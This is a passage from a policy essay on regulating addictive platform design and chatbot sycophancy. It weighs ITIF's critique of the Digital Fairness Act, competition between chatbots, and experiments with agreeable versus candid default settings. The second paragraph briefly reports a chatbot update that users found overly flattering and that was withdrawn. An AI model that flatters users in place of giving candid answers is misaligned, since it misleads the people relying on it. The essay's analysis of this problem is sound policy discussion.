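ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, makes a similar objection to the Digital Fairness Act. Its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, argues that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction. He also asks whether books and television would count as addictive if the test is "excessive" use, a question the proposal's supporters need to answer. But the case for helping people control their use rests on evidence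 such as the experiment with phone limits, not on a diagnosis. The null results on attitudes don't affect that evidence, so they weaken rules meant to reduce polarization more than rules meant to reduce compulsive use.

Competition may also work better for chatbots than for social networks, because a person can change chatbots without losing any friends. OpenAI withdrew its April update within days, after users complained publicly and without any order from a regulator. But a chatbot's stored memory makes it harder to leave, and if people prefer flattering replies, a company that offers candid ones may lose customers. Users noticed the April update because the change was sudden, and they might not notice the same change spread over a year.

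User-chosen settings are a less intrusive option. Someone who dislikes flattery can already ask a chatbot for blunt criticism, much as Bluesky users can pick a feed built around their own interests. The uptake data from feeds suggest that few people would do this, though chatbots are a different product. A company could test this by randomly giving new users an agreeable default, a candid default or a screen that makes them choose, as Johnson and Goldstein did with organ donation. If most of those who had to choose picked the candid version and still used it six months later, a well-placed setting might be enough. If they later switched to the agreeable version, researchers would also need to ask whether they were glad they had switched.
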